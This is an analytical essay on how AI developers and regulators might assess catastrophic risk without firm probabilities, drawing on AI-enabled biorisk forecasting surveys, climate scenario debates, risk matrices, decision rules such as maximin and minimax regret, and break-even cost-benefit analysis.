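Capability thresholds were supposed to let developers act without estimating how likely a catastrophe was. Overall risk assessments reintroduce that estimate, usually in words rather than numbers. *CB Threat Models*, from the same set of notes on Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible". In July 2026 Anthropic rated the alignment risk from Claude Opus 5 as very low. By September it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, citing its August Risk Report. The change in wording shows that the assessment got worse, but not by how much.

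The August report relies on many such phrases in its argument. One of its main claims is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in all contexts is "very unlikely". It supports this with four claims that such misalignment, or a version of it, is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training process itself and direct tests.

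Four such claims together lower the probability further if they are independent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "unlikely" means 15%, "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and the analysts would have started from even odds. Two claims of each kind would bring the probability down to about 0.6% if they rested on entirely separate evidence, but only to about 15% if all four rested on the same evidence. People could call either figure "very unlikely" in ordinary speech, even though one is about 25 times the other.

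A developer could convert likelihood ratings such as "low" to percentages on a standard scale, as UK officials do for attacks. The percentages would still be based on judgment, but outsiders could compare them across reports and check them against a stated limit. Outsiders can't check a rating of "low" against a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, because people who agree on the word may disagree about the risk by a factor of a hundred.

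## Working out consequences under a stated condition

Conditional scenario analysis assumes that a stated condition holds and works out the consequences. A developer that can only call its overall risk "low" can still work on the narrower question of how much more likely an epidemic would be if a model could coach a novice through making a virus.

### Building the chain

The condition must be precise enough for people to agree later on whether it has been met. "AI becomes good at biology" is too vague. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a condition that researchers could check. AI must enable an extra 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to synthesise viruses as complex as influenza, and an expert panel must rate AI-assisted attack plans as "satisfactory".

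But too much detail makes a condition extremely unlikely to occur, as with the UK's flood scenario. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report from the US Climate Change Science Program, suggests treating each scenario as a range of similar futures, so Righetti's condition is best read as "around 10%".

Analysts then trace the paths from the condition to the harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, does this for six kinds of catastrophe. The biological path runs from a hazard (a model with dangerous abilities) through an event (somebody releases a biological agent) to a consequence (mass injury and death). One condition can usually lead to harm by several paths. Righetti traced only the one in which lone attackers or very small groups engineer a virus to start an epidemic, and says anthrax and state misuse need separate analysis.

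Next, analysts estimate the probability of each step assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of would-be attackers manage to make a pathogen, and that 10% of all would-be attackers are careful enough to escape detection. Skilled people may also be careful people, and if half of those who make a pathogen escape detection, then 5% of would-be attackers do both. Multiplying the two 10% figures would give only 1%. Dividing a path into many steps can also make almost any harm look unlikely, because ten steps that each succeed 70% of the time multiply to 3%. This is especially misleading if the analyst forgets that attackers who fail once can try again.

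Righetti's chain needs six estimates: how many people of each type there are, what share could make the virus in a laboratory, what share would still be caught or stopped, what share would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die. The table shows the main results. The row on attempts is a rough calculation from the other rows.

| | Baseline | If the condition holds |
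|---|---|---|
| People who could engineer a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance that any one of them tries in a year | 1 in 12 million | 1 in 19 million |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| 90% range for that chance | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti thought less likely to try than biologists with PhDs. The change would move this risk from band 2 to band 3 over the two-year period that UK officials use when assessing attacks.

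Once analysts have worked out the chain, they can look for safeguards that interrupt many paths. Screening orders for synthetic DNA can stop an attacker no matter which AI model gave the advice, and it still works after a thief has copied the model. But it doesn't stop someone who takes a finished virus from a laboratory. Analysts who disagree about which path is most likely can still agree on a safeguard that blocks most of them.

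Finally, they record their assumptions. Righetti put the risk model online so that readers can change the numbers. This is useful because a condition about an AI model's ability can bring in assumptions about people's behavior. In Righetti's scenario, the share of people who try each year also doubles in every group except the PhD biologists. Without that doubling, the annual risk would be roughly 0.6% instead of 1.0%, judging by the published central values.

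Analysts should also record whether the scenario already includes a response to the danger. *Global-Change Scenarios* describes the circular argument that can otherwise result. Officials assume strict climate policy, find that emissions stay moderate, and conclude that strict policy is unnecessary. A developer would make the same mistake if it estimated the harm with safeguards working, then used the low estimate to justify removing them.

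### With and without probabilities

Chin's flowcharts contain no probabilities. Bank stress tests similarly check whether a bank would survive a stated recession, and developers following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are also expected to map paths to harm. This version of the method gives only consequences, which are enough for some decisions. If a developer assumes that a thief has its model's weights, it will find that the classifiers on its own servers don't prevent misuse of the stolen copy and that it can't withdraw that copy. It can then start planning for a theft, and the plan will be equally good whether the chance of theft is 1% or 20%.

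The developer can't judge from consequences alone whether the plan deserves more money than something else. Relying on them alone also leaves the developer open to being misled by a vivid but far-fetched story, since an imaginative analyst can connect almost any model to almost any disaster.

The other version adds a probability of harm, given that the condition holds. Righetti's 1.0% is an estimate of this kind. It is more informative than a flowchart, but the range of 0.15% to 13% shows how little anyone knows about some of the steps. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) reviewed the report and gave their own estimates, with a median of 0.6%. This is fairly close to Righetti's estimate, but reviewers who have just read an author's figure are likely to stay near it.

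### Putting the condition's probability back

Neither version gives the overall probability of the harm. For that, an analyst needs the probability that the condition comes true, which the formula below calls *q*:

P(H) = *q* × P(H|C) + (1 − *q*) × P(H|not C)

H is the harm and C is the condition. P(H|C) is the probability of the harm if the condition holds, and P(H|not C) is its probability if the condition fails. The overall probability of the harm, P(H), is the average of these two, weighted by how likely the condition is to hold or fail.

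*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, is the largest published attempt to estimate these terms for AI and biology. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Of the experts, 78% had doctorates and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The organisers invited about 1,500 experts to a survey that could take 5 to 15 hours, so those who finished it may have been unusually interested in the danger.

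Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, first without conditions and then under 13 assumptions about what AI models could do by early 2026. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% under the assumption that AI matched the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

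In the survey, the median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. It fell to 0.4% if developers also kept the weights of the most capable models closed, AI companies protected against jailbreaks, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Together these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk. No single developer could achieve that reduction, because the closed-weights condition applies to all of the most capable models.

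The table puts these figures into the formula, with 0.3% as the risk if the condition fails.

| *q* | AI matches the virology team | AI enables half of non-experts | AI enables half of non-experts, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.42% | 0.40% | 0.31% |
| 0.5 | 0.90% | 0.78% | 0.35% |
| 0.9 | 1.38% | 1.16% | 0.39% |

Without safeguards, the overall risk depends heavily on *q*. Raising *q* from 0.1 to 0.9 more than triples the risk in the virology column. With safeguards, *q* hardly matters, because the risk is nearly the same whether or not the condition holds. People who disagree strongly about how fast AI will improve could therefore accept the same estimate of the risk with safeguards.

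Using 0.3% in this way is a shortcut. The experts gave that figure without assuming anything about the condition, so it already includes whatever chance they thought the condition had. Someone who believed both medians would have to put *q* at 20% or less, because at 20% the cases where the condition holds would already account for the full 0.3% (0.2 × 1.5%). If that person's *q* was 10%, the risk without the condition would be 0.17%, and the overall risk would be 0.3% instead of the table's 0.42%. At high values of *q* the shortcut makes almost no difference. The medians may also come from different people, so this is only a rough check on whether the answers are consistent.

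### A condition met years early

Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute then tested existing models with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also met another of the conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

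The forecasters were badly wrong about *q*, which is a good argument for asking about the condition separately. If they had given only an overall risk, nobody could have told how much of it depended on slow progress in AI. But they also gave a conditional estimate, so a reader could set *q* to 1 and get a new overall risk of 1.5% without repeating the survey.

Whether the reader *should* do that is less clear. If a test turns out to be much easier for AI than experts expected, passing it may also mean less than they expected. Forecasters gave the 1.5% figure on the condition that AI could troubleshoot experiments as well as a top virologist, and they may have pictured models that were equally good at everything else an attacker needs.

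Parry, Williams and colleagues give some evidence on this in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a follow-up survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the laboratory trial with 153 novices. The survey took place after o3 had passed the virology test, yet the median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, even under a slightly broader definition that also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The panel was different, and individual answers varied enormously, with the middle half running from 0.005% to 1%. Still, a reader who had mechanically moved to 1.5% would have been far above this group's median.

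Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning that the models had not significantly helped the novices, 26 lowered their estimates, nine raised them and 30 made no change. The median fell to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues also asked what a future trial would imply. If 25% of novices with AI completed the main tasks, against 5% without it, the median risk rose to 0.7%. So a fivefold increase in laboratory success only about doubled the risk. This is plausible because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill, and the survey's definition includes accidental releases, which may not involve novices. If half of participants succeeded, the median risk was 1.3%.

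The 2025 experts had therefore treated a high score on a troubleshooting test as slightly more alarming than this group would find a trial in which half the novices succeeded. In the actual trial, which used models from about the same time as o3, about 5% succeeded. The test was a poor substitute for laboratory results, and the 1.5% estimate for a high score was probably too high. It may not be too high for the much stronger models released since. A better condition would be the result that matters most, such as success in the laboratory, even if researchers need months to check it.

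### Climate scenarios without probabilities

Climate researchers have argued for more than two decades about whether to publish scenarios without saying how likely they are. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions over the twenty-first century. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) explains that the IPCC team used six computer models and widely varying assumptions, and held that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of the results. Emissions in 2100 were 30 billion tonnes of carbon in one prominent scenario and 5.2 billion in another.

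The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in 2001 that people deciding how to respond to climate change need to know how likely these outcomes are. If experts don't supply probabilities, users will invent their own, and IPCC (2007) summarises the concern on Schneider's side of the debate that they would do so without the established techniques for controlling bias. Even a specialist's subjective estimate should be better than a guess from someone who has only read the summary.

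Two of the scenarios' developers, Grubler and Nakicenovic, replied within weeks. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), they argued that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. They thought social systems were fundamentally different from natural ones because future emissions depend on what people choose to do. According to van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions*, this side also feared that made-up expert probabilities would hide uncertainty instead of describing it. Schneider answered that natural scientists also often have to estimate probabilities for things they can't measure.

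Users soon assigned their own likelihoods to the scenarios, as Schneider had predicted. Wigley and Raper treated them as equally likely in a 2001 study of future temperatures, and *Global-Change Scenarios* reports that many others counted scenarios or assumed that every value in the range was equally likely. The developers had called their main scenarios "equally sound" and said this did not mean equally likely, but they did not explain what it meant.

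Assigning equal odds is also less neutral than it sounds, because the resulting probabilities depend on how the developers grouped the scenarios, which has nothing to do with what is likely to happen. The IPCC sorted its scenarios into four families, then divided one of them, A1, into three groups, which made six groups in all. A1 gets a probability of 50% if users weight the six groups equally, but 25% if they weight the four families equally.

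Scenarios without numerical probabilities still depend on judgments of likelihood, since somebody has to think each one likely enough to be worth developing. *Global-Change Scenarios* adds that users may assume experts consider a scenario probable because it was included, and that users tend to overestimate the likelihood of vivid extremes. It finds the case for assigning probabilities strongest when a scenario describes a single quantity, such as total emissions, and weaker when it describes a whole society. Where numbers are too hard to justify, it suggests cruder descriptions such as "more likely" and "less likely".

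### The highest scenario as "business as usual"

A later set of climate scenarios tests both positions. The highest, RCP8.5, has a warming effect of 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100. Its developers placed it near the top of the range of scenarios without climate policy. Many researchers nevertheless used it as "business as usual", meaning what would happen if governments did nothing new, and news reports often presented the results as the expected future.

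Hausfather and Peters criticised this practice in *Nature* in 2020. Reaching the emissions in RCP8.5 would generally take a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, which exceeds some estimates of recoverable coal. They thought existing policies put the world on course for about 3°C of warming, compared with nearly 5°C in RCP8.5. They wanted researchers to keep using the scenario, but to label it as an unlikely worst case and study more plausible ones alongside it.

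Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy replied later that year that RCP8.5 had matched actual cumulative carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 to within 1%, and that it remained useful for studying the period up to 2050. This is a reasonable defence of using it for the next few decades, but much weaker support for using it to describe 2100, because the scenarios had barely separated by 2020 and the disputed growth in coal use comes later.

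The episode mostly supports Schneider. "Business as usual" is a claim about likelihood, and people used it in place of the missing probabilities. But a number might not have prevented the mistake. The developers had said that the scenario was near the top of the range, and others dropped that description when they reused the results. A likelihood label is therefore useful only if people keep it with the scenario's name. UK planners had the same problem with swine flu, when people mistook a reasonable worst case for a forecast.

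Grubler and Nakicenovic's position also has merit. To give RCP8.5 a good probability in advance, experts would have had to foresee how cheap solar power would become and what dozens of governments would decide. Such estimates can be badly wrong, as they were when a result that the AI forecasters expected after 2030 arrived in 2025. Experts need much less foresight to warn roughly that a scenario is extreme than to give a percentage, and for RCP8.5 a rough warning would have been enough.

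As a compromise, Van Vuuren and colleagues estimated probabilities within each of the broad stories behind the IPCC's scenarios, but gave no probability to the stories themselves. The range of likely growth rates for the world economy, for example, is narrower if one assumes that globalisation continues rapidly. They ran their energy model 750 times with inputs drawn from these narrower ranges. Without climate policy, total emissions for the century came out between 800 billion and 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon. In the formula's terms, they estimated P(H|C) for each story and left the reader to judge *q*.

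### Storylines

Some climate scientists defend leaving out probability altogether. Shepherd and colleagues set out this approach in 2018 under the name "storylines". A storyline is a physically consistent account of how a past event unfolded or how a future one plausibly could, with no probability assigned in advance.

For example, researchers might take a storm that once flooded a city and work out how much rain the same storm would drop if the climate were 2°C warmer. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so the storm could drop roughly 14% more rain. Engineers can then check whether the city's flood defences would cope, without estimating how often such storms will occur.

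The best argument for this method is that it separates what scientists know well from what they don't. They understand why warm air holds more water, but their models often disagree about how winds and storm tracks will change in a particular region. A single overall probability combines the two, so uncertainty about storms can obscure a solid finding about rainfall. A storyline keeps that finding visible. It also lets planners start from a known weakness, such as a low flood wall, and work backwards to the weather that would expose it.

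A storyline can still mislead people about the overall danger. If this kind of storm became half as common but each one dropped 14% more rain, the city might be safer overall, though readers who saw only the storyline would probably conclude that it was in more danger.

The defence also applies only partly to AI. In a storyline, the physics of water vapour firmly links the condition to the consequence. The links in an AI scenario are usually weaker, as the gap between test scores and laboratory results showed. A developer can be confident that its filters would be useless if the model's weights were stolen, but much less sure how many novices would succeed with the stolen model.

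### Asking what likelihood would change the decision

Lempert and colleagues, including Nakicenovic, who in 2001 had opposed assigning probabilities, propose another way to handle *q*. Analysts usually estimate probabilities first and then choose the policy with the best expected result. Lempert and colleagues would start with the policies. A computer generates many plausible futures, and analysts identify those in which a proposed policy does badly, then look for cheap ways to protect against them. They consider likelihood last, by asking how probable the remaining bad futures would have to be for a different policy to be better.

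In one climate study, the choice of near-term policy depended mainly on the chance of severe damage and the chance of a highly variable climate. Decision-makers could concentrate on those two uncertainties and spend less time arguing about the rest. Lempert and colleagues admit that their approach is in many respects more subjective than the usual one, because choosing a policy means deciding openly which bad futures to stay exposed to. Analysts also choose the models, the ranges and the policies to compare, so reviewers should ask which plausible futures were left out.

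The 2025 survey figures show how much easier this can make a decision. Suppose a developer will press for mandatory DNA screening if the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic is above 0.5% (an invented limit). With a risk of 0.3% if the condition fails and 1.5% if it holds, the overall risk passes the limit when *q* is above about 17%. The developer's staff don't have to agree on whether *q* is 30% or 90%, because both lead to the same decision. If new evidence lowered the conditional risk from 1.5% to 0.7%, *q* would have to be above 50%, so the two estimates would lead to different decisions.

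## Ranking risks and dividing a budget without likelihoods

A developer deciding whether to press for DNA screening only has to know whether the risk exceeds a threshold. Dividing a safety budget is harder, because money spent on one danger can't be spent on another.

### What a probability adds to a ranking

An article on counterterrorism spending in Slate gives the standard formula for what a safeguard is worth:

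annual benefit = chance of the harm in a year × loss if it happens × share of the risk removed

A safeguard is worth buying if this benefit is greater than its annual cost. A buyer who can't afford every worthwhile safeguard starts with those that bring the most benefit per dollar. Multiplying each loss by its annual probability expresses them all in dollars a year, so the buyer can compare a small cut in the risk of a huge loss with a large cut in the risk of a modest one.

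The hypothetical developer's risk register lists a breach of customer data, the theft of model weights and a biological attack planned with its model's help. The developer has $10 million to spend this year and one possible project for each risk, and each project would cost the full $10 million. The figures in the table are invented.

| | Data breach | Weight theft | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|---|
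| Chance in a year | 20% | 0.5% to 5% | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Loss if it happens | $120 million | $2 billion | $1 trillion |
| Share of the risk removed | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Annual benefit | $12 million | $4 million to $40 million | $0.05 million to $50 million |

Only the breach has enough past cases to support a single figure. The range for the attack is so wide that the project could be worth five times its cost or almost nothing. The losses include harm to the public. A company that counted only its own losses would put a much lower figure on the attack, because it could never lose more than it was worth.

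Scoring the dangers on a likelihood-impact matrix would not solve the problem. Suppose the annual chance is 2% for a theft and 1 in 10,000 for an attack. The average annual loss is then $24 million for breaches, $40 million for theft and $100 million for attacks. Suppose the developer scores these dangers using the UK's five likelihood bands and an invented five-level impact scale, on which level 4 starts at $100 million and level 5 at $1 billion. Over five years, the breach is in likelihood band 5, the theft in band 4 and the attack in band 1. Multiplying likelihood by impact gives the breach a score of 20 (5 × 4), the theft 20 (4 × 5) and the attack 5 (1 × 5), so the attack ranks last even though it has the largest average loss.

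Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that matrices do worst in this kind of case, where the rare hazards are also the severe ones. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes Cox's fuel-leak example, in which a matrix from a US military standard ranks two hazards in the wrong order. Talbot (2018) defends matrices as a quick way to get results from a workshop, but cites Cox's finding that they can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

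The developer could not decide what to fund from a ranking of dangers alone, even a correct one. At these probabilities the attack has the largest average loss, but the project to counter it removes so little of the risk that its benefit is only $5 million, compared with $12 million for the breach project.

### What each substitute leaves out

Capability thresholds sort models by what they can do, without ranking the threats those models pose. If a new model crosses a biological threshold and a cyber threshold in the same month, an if-then commitment requires the developer to put both sets of safeguards in place or delay. That is clear guidance on release, but the test results can't show the developer whether its next ten hires should work on biology or on network security. Thresholds derived from a common limit on risk would be easier to compare, but only because they would be based on likelihoods.

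Planners can rank worst-case scenarios by the size of the loss, but a risk then ranks higher simply because somebody imagined a larger loss for it. The table lists theft at $2 billion because the scenario behind that entry is a mainly commercial loss. If the scenario were instead a thief using the weights to plan a biological attack, the loss would be about $1 trillion and theft would rank equal with the attack, even though the company's security was the same. The choice of scenario also changes the likelihood score, as it did in the UK, and a ranking by loss alone ignores that change.

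Planners can't rank options by their conditional savings when the conditions differ. Suppose a plan for responding to stolen model weights would save $30 million a year if a theft occurred, and a campaign for DNA screening would save $100 million a year if models could coach novices through making a virus. If the theft has a 50% chance and the coaching ability a 10% chance, the plan would save more on average, at $15 million a year compared with $10 million for the campaign.

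Planners can often compare projects that address the same danger without knowing how likely that danger is. If one project removes 40% of the theft risk for $10 million and another removes 30% for $5 million, the cheaper project removes more risk per dollar whether the chance of theft is 0.5% or 5%. The missing probability matters much more when the developer decides how much to spend on each danger than when it decides how to spend that amount.

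### Four rules and three different answers

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for making decisions when probabilities are missing or disputed. The table applies three of them to the developer's $10 million and, for comparison, adds expected value, which requires a probability.

| Rule | Breach project | Theft project | Attack project | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tackle the largest possible loss | $120 million | $2 billion | $1 trillion | Attack |
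| Maximise the guaranteed benefit | $12 million | $4 million | $0.05 million | Breach |
| Minimise the maximum regret | $38 million | $46 million | $39.95 million | Breach |
| Maximise expected value, at 2% for theft and 1 in 10,000 for an attack | $12 million | $16 million | $5 million | Theft |

Maximising the guaranteed benefit is a form of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. A cautious developer following this rule would choose the breach project to avoid wasting $10 million, since the project is worth $12 million whatever the other probabilities turn out to be. But a developer could also see caution as tackling the largest possible loss, and would then choose the attack project to guard against a catastrophe.

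Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage put forward in 1951, selects the project with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the difference between the benefit of the chosen project and the benefit of the best project given the true probabilities. If the developer funds the breach project, its regret is greatest when the attack is as likely as the range allows, because it gets $12 million instead of $50 million, a regret of $38 million. The maximum regret is $46 million for the theft project, which could yield $4 million instead of $50 million, and $39.95 million for the attack project, which could yield $0.05 million instead of $40 million. The rule therefore selects the breach project.

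Minimizing maximum regret is a sensible way to avoid a very embarrassing mistake, but the choice between two projects can depend on whether a third is available. With only the breach and theft projects available, the maximum regrets are $28 million for breach and $8 million for theft, so the developer should fund theft. With only the breach and attack projects, they are $38 million for breach and $11.95 million for attack, so it should fund attack. Yet when all three are available, it should fund breach. A manager who wanted the breach project could get it chosen over theft by adding the attack project to the list, without any intention of funding the attack project.

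Expected value doesn't have this defect, but it requires someone to supply the probabilities. Some users of the climate scenarios treated every possibility as equally likely, a principle that Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls essentially arbitrary. If every probability within a range is equally likely, the attack project is worth $25 million on average and the theft project $22 million. But the developer could just as reasonably give equal weight to each tenfold step, so that the interval from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 counts as much as the one from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The attack project is then worth about $7 million and the theft project about $16 million.

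### When to follow the worst case

Maximin is most attractive when one option could end in disaster. Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, takes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A gives you either $100 or a bullet, and option B gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people who didn't know the odds would choose B.

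Building on the work of John Rawls, Gardiner defends the rule for cases where the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about the gains that caution gives up, and would find the worst outcome of the rejected option intolerable. Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic, which Sunstein finds puzzling because anyone who can dismiss a threat as unrealistic must have some idea of its probability.

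Sunstein's main objection is that people usually do care about the gains. A government that eliminated every worst case connected with AI would also lose large benefits to health, safety and income. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) says the rule is generally a "terrible idea" for regulation but is attractive under four conditions. One is that the worst cases are very bad and "not improbable", which again requires a judgement about likelihood.

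Economists also have a standard objection, that only someone infinitely averse to risk would always follow the worst case. Sunstein rejects this objection where there are truly no probabilities to go on, but accepts that it could work where the probability has a known and low upper limit. The developer's range for an attack stops at 1 in 1,000, so the objection applies to it. The social theorist Jon Elster held that, under uncertainty and when the options' best outcomes are equally good, it is rational to act as if the worst were certain to happen. By that rule, the developer would value the attack project at $50 billion a year, a thousand times its value at the top of the range.

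Sunstein more usefully suggests comparing the stakes roughly, without probabilities. A regulator can ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much it would lose by guarding against the worst case. Suppose that allowing a new technology, rather than banning it, would bring anything from a net loss of $10 million to a net gain of $2 billion a year. A regulator that looked only at the worst case would ban the technology, and might give up $2 billion to avoid losing $10 million. If the range instead ran from a $2 billion loss to a $10 million gain, the ban would look wise.

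The developer can't use this reasoning for its budget, because none of its projects removes the worst case. Gardiner's chooser avoids the bullet by taking option B. The developer would give up $12 million of protection against breaches to make its worst case 5% less likely, and whether that is a good exchange depends on how likely the worst case was to begin with. A decision not to build a model at all fits the theory better, because it would rule out misuse of that model.

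### Break-even probabilities

A developer that can't agree on a probability can calculate how high it would have to be. The break-even probability is the likelihood above which a safeguard is worth its cost:

break-even probability = cost ÷ (loss × share of the risk removed)

For the theft project this is $10 million ÷ ($2 billion × 40%), or 1.25% a year. For the attack project it is 1 in 5,000. Staff then only have to agree on whether the annual chance of theft is above or below 1.25%.

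The method gives a clear answer when the whole range lies on one side of the break-even point. In Sunstein's example, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, so it is worth having even at the low end. Both of the developer's break-even points fall inside its ranges, so it still doesn't know whether either project is worth the money.

Break-even probabilities don't rank the projects either. The attack project has the lowest one, but that is no advantage if the true probability of an attack is even lower. The developer can fund only one project, so it has to compare them with each other as well as with their cost. The theft project beats the breach project if the chance of theft is above 1.5%. The attack project beats the breach project if the chance of an attack is above about 1 in 4,200, and it beats the theft project only if theft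 is less than 62.5 times as likely as an attack. Experts who won't estimate the probability of either danger might still say that theft is at least a hundred times as likely as an attack, which would be enough to rank the theft project above the attack project.

The answer also depends on how well the safeguard works, which may be as hard to estimate as the probability. If the attack project removed 1% of the risk instead of 5%, its break-even probability would rise to 1 in 1,000, the top of the range.

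### Break-even analysis in US regulation

US agencies follow Circular A-4, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on weighing the costs and benefits of regulations. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) reports that OMB issued a revised version in 2023, but the government withdrew it in January 2025 and went back to the 2003 version. Agencies should carry out a "threshold" or break-even analysis when the benefits or costs they can't quantify are likely to be important, according to OMB wording quoted in the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018). The agency works out how small the unquantified benefits could be before the rule stopped being worthwhile. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives the example of a water-quality rule that costs $105 million a year, which is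 worthwhile only if people value the cleaner rivers at that much or more.

The 2003 circular also lets an agency postpone a decision while it gathers data, but warns that delay has costs. Postponement is a poor option for an unprecedented catastrophe, because the agency could establish its frequency only by observing such catastrophes.

Break-even analysis is well suited to security regulation. According to *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations*, security rules have largely not undergone the full cost-benefit analysis that is routine for transport and the environment, partly because the probabilities are so poorly understood. RAND combined break-even analysis with a computer model of terrorism risk to study a rule on travel documents at US land borders. The Transportation Security Administration's 2024 proposal for pipelines and railways, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk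 Management*, also includes a break-even analysis.

A recent Coast Guard rule on cybersecurity in ports and shipping shows what the method can add. The rule costs about $139 million a year, and the agency said it was unable to put a value on the benefits, according to GAO's *Department of Homeland Security, United States Coast Guard* (2025). The text of the rule in the Federal Register (2025) describes a 2017 cyber attack that cost a global shipping company nearly $300 million. Counting only such direct losses and ignoring inflation, the rule would pay for itself if it prevented one such attack about every two years. That is a demanding standard, but including losses from delayed cargo and empty shelves would make it easier to meet. The calculation gives readers a specific figure to dispute, which they would not have if the analysis stopped at calling the benefits unquantifiable.

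The calculation assumes that the rule would prevent attacks. The National Academies point out that none of OMB's methods, including break-even analysis, inherently addresses the link between a regulation and its hoped-for benefits. The Mercatus Center gave a TSA analysis of an aircraft rule 4 out of 5 for its treatment of uncertainty, which consisted of break-even figures for four attack scenarios, but 0 out of 5 for evidence that the rule would work.

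In *Breaking Bad?*, Farber (2014) raises the more basic objection that agencies turn to break-even analysis when they can't estimate a probability, and there is little reason to think they can reliably estimate its upper and lower limits instead. Officials had not anticipated that terrorists would fly passenger jets into buildings or that a tsunami would cause nuclear meltdowns. Groupthink and years of uneventful experience can lead an agency to set the upper limit too low, and the limit then becomes an excuse to ignore anything beyond it.

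Farber also warns against asking only whether the chance of harm probably exceeds the break-even point. Suppose the developer's experts are 70% confident that the annual chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000,000 and 30% confident that it is 1 in 1,000. The average, weighted by confidence, is about 1 in 3,300. That is above the break-even point of 1 in 5,000, so the project would be worth about $15 million, or 1.5 times its cost, even though the chance of an attack is probably far below the break-even point.

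Farber also criticizes break-even analysis for encouraging agencies to treat a decision as a choice between the proposal and nothing. The US Justice Department's proposed standards for preventing rape in prisons passed their break-even test so easily that several commenters asked for stricter ones. The department refused, for reasons Farber considers dubious. Agencies can reduce this problem by testing the parts of a rule separately. In the Coast Guard's rule, the required penetration tests (simulated attacks by specialists) account for about $11 million of the annual cost. They would pay for themselves by preventing one $300 million loss every 27 years, a much easier standard than the whole rule must meet.

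A total can also mislead in the other direction. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook for Policymakers* calculates that the $72 billion the US government spent on domestic counterterrorism in 2016 would be worthwhile if it prevented some 4,800 deaths a year, valuing each life at $15 million. Cato considers that number very high, and it is high compared with the attacks on record. But preventing one attack per century that would have killed 480,000 people would meet the same standard, and we can't tell from the record whether the spending does that. A figure for the whole programme also can't show whether the last billion dollars was well spent.

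Despite these faults, break-even analysis is better than leaving out dangers that nobody can measure. In *Uncertainty*, Farber (2012) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to discuss terrorist attacks in its environmental impact statements because it could not quantify the risk. Leaving the attacks out gave them, in practice, a weight of zero.

### Do spending decisions imply probabilities anyway?

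Some theorists think that a planner who refuses to state probabilities will still act on them. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald studied decision rules for which no alternative does at least as well in every case and better in some. He proved that, under fairly general conditions, every such rule either matches the choices of someone who assigns probabilities and minimises expected loss, or can be approximated by such choices as closely as one likes. Savage went further in 1954, showing that a person whose choices meet certain standards of consistency behaves as if they assigned a single probability to every event and maximised expected utility, where utility measures how much they value each outcome.

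The practical argument is that inconsistent decisions waste money. Suppose the developer has money to spare and turns down the attack project, which costs $10 million and removes 5% of the risk. That makes sense only if the chance of an attack is below 1 in 5,000. A month later, another department spends $10 million on a project that removes 2% of the same risk, which makes sense only if the chance is above 1 in 2,000. No probability justifies both decisions, and the developer could have removed 5% of the risk for the same money.

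If the developer's decisions are consistent, outsiders who know what losses it had in mind can also infer limits on its probabilities. If it funds the theft project because it expects the most benefit from that project, it must put the chance of theft above 1.5% a year and think theft more than 62.5 times as likely as an attack. Outsiders need to know the losses because a company that feared a $10 trillion attack would make the same choices if it thought an attack a tenth as likely.

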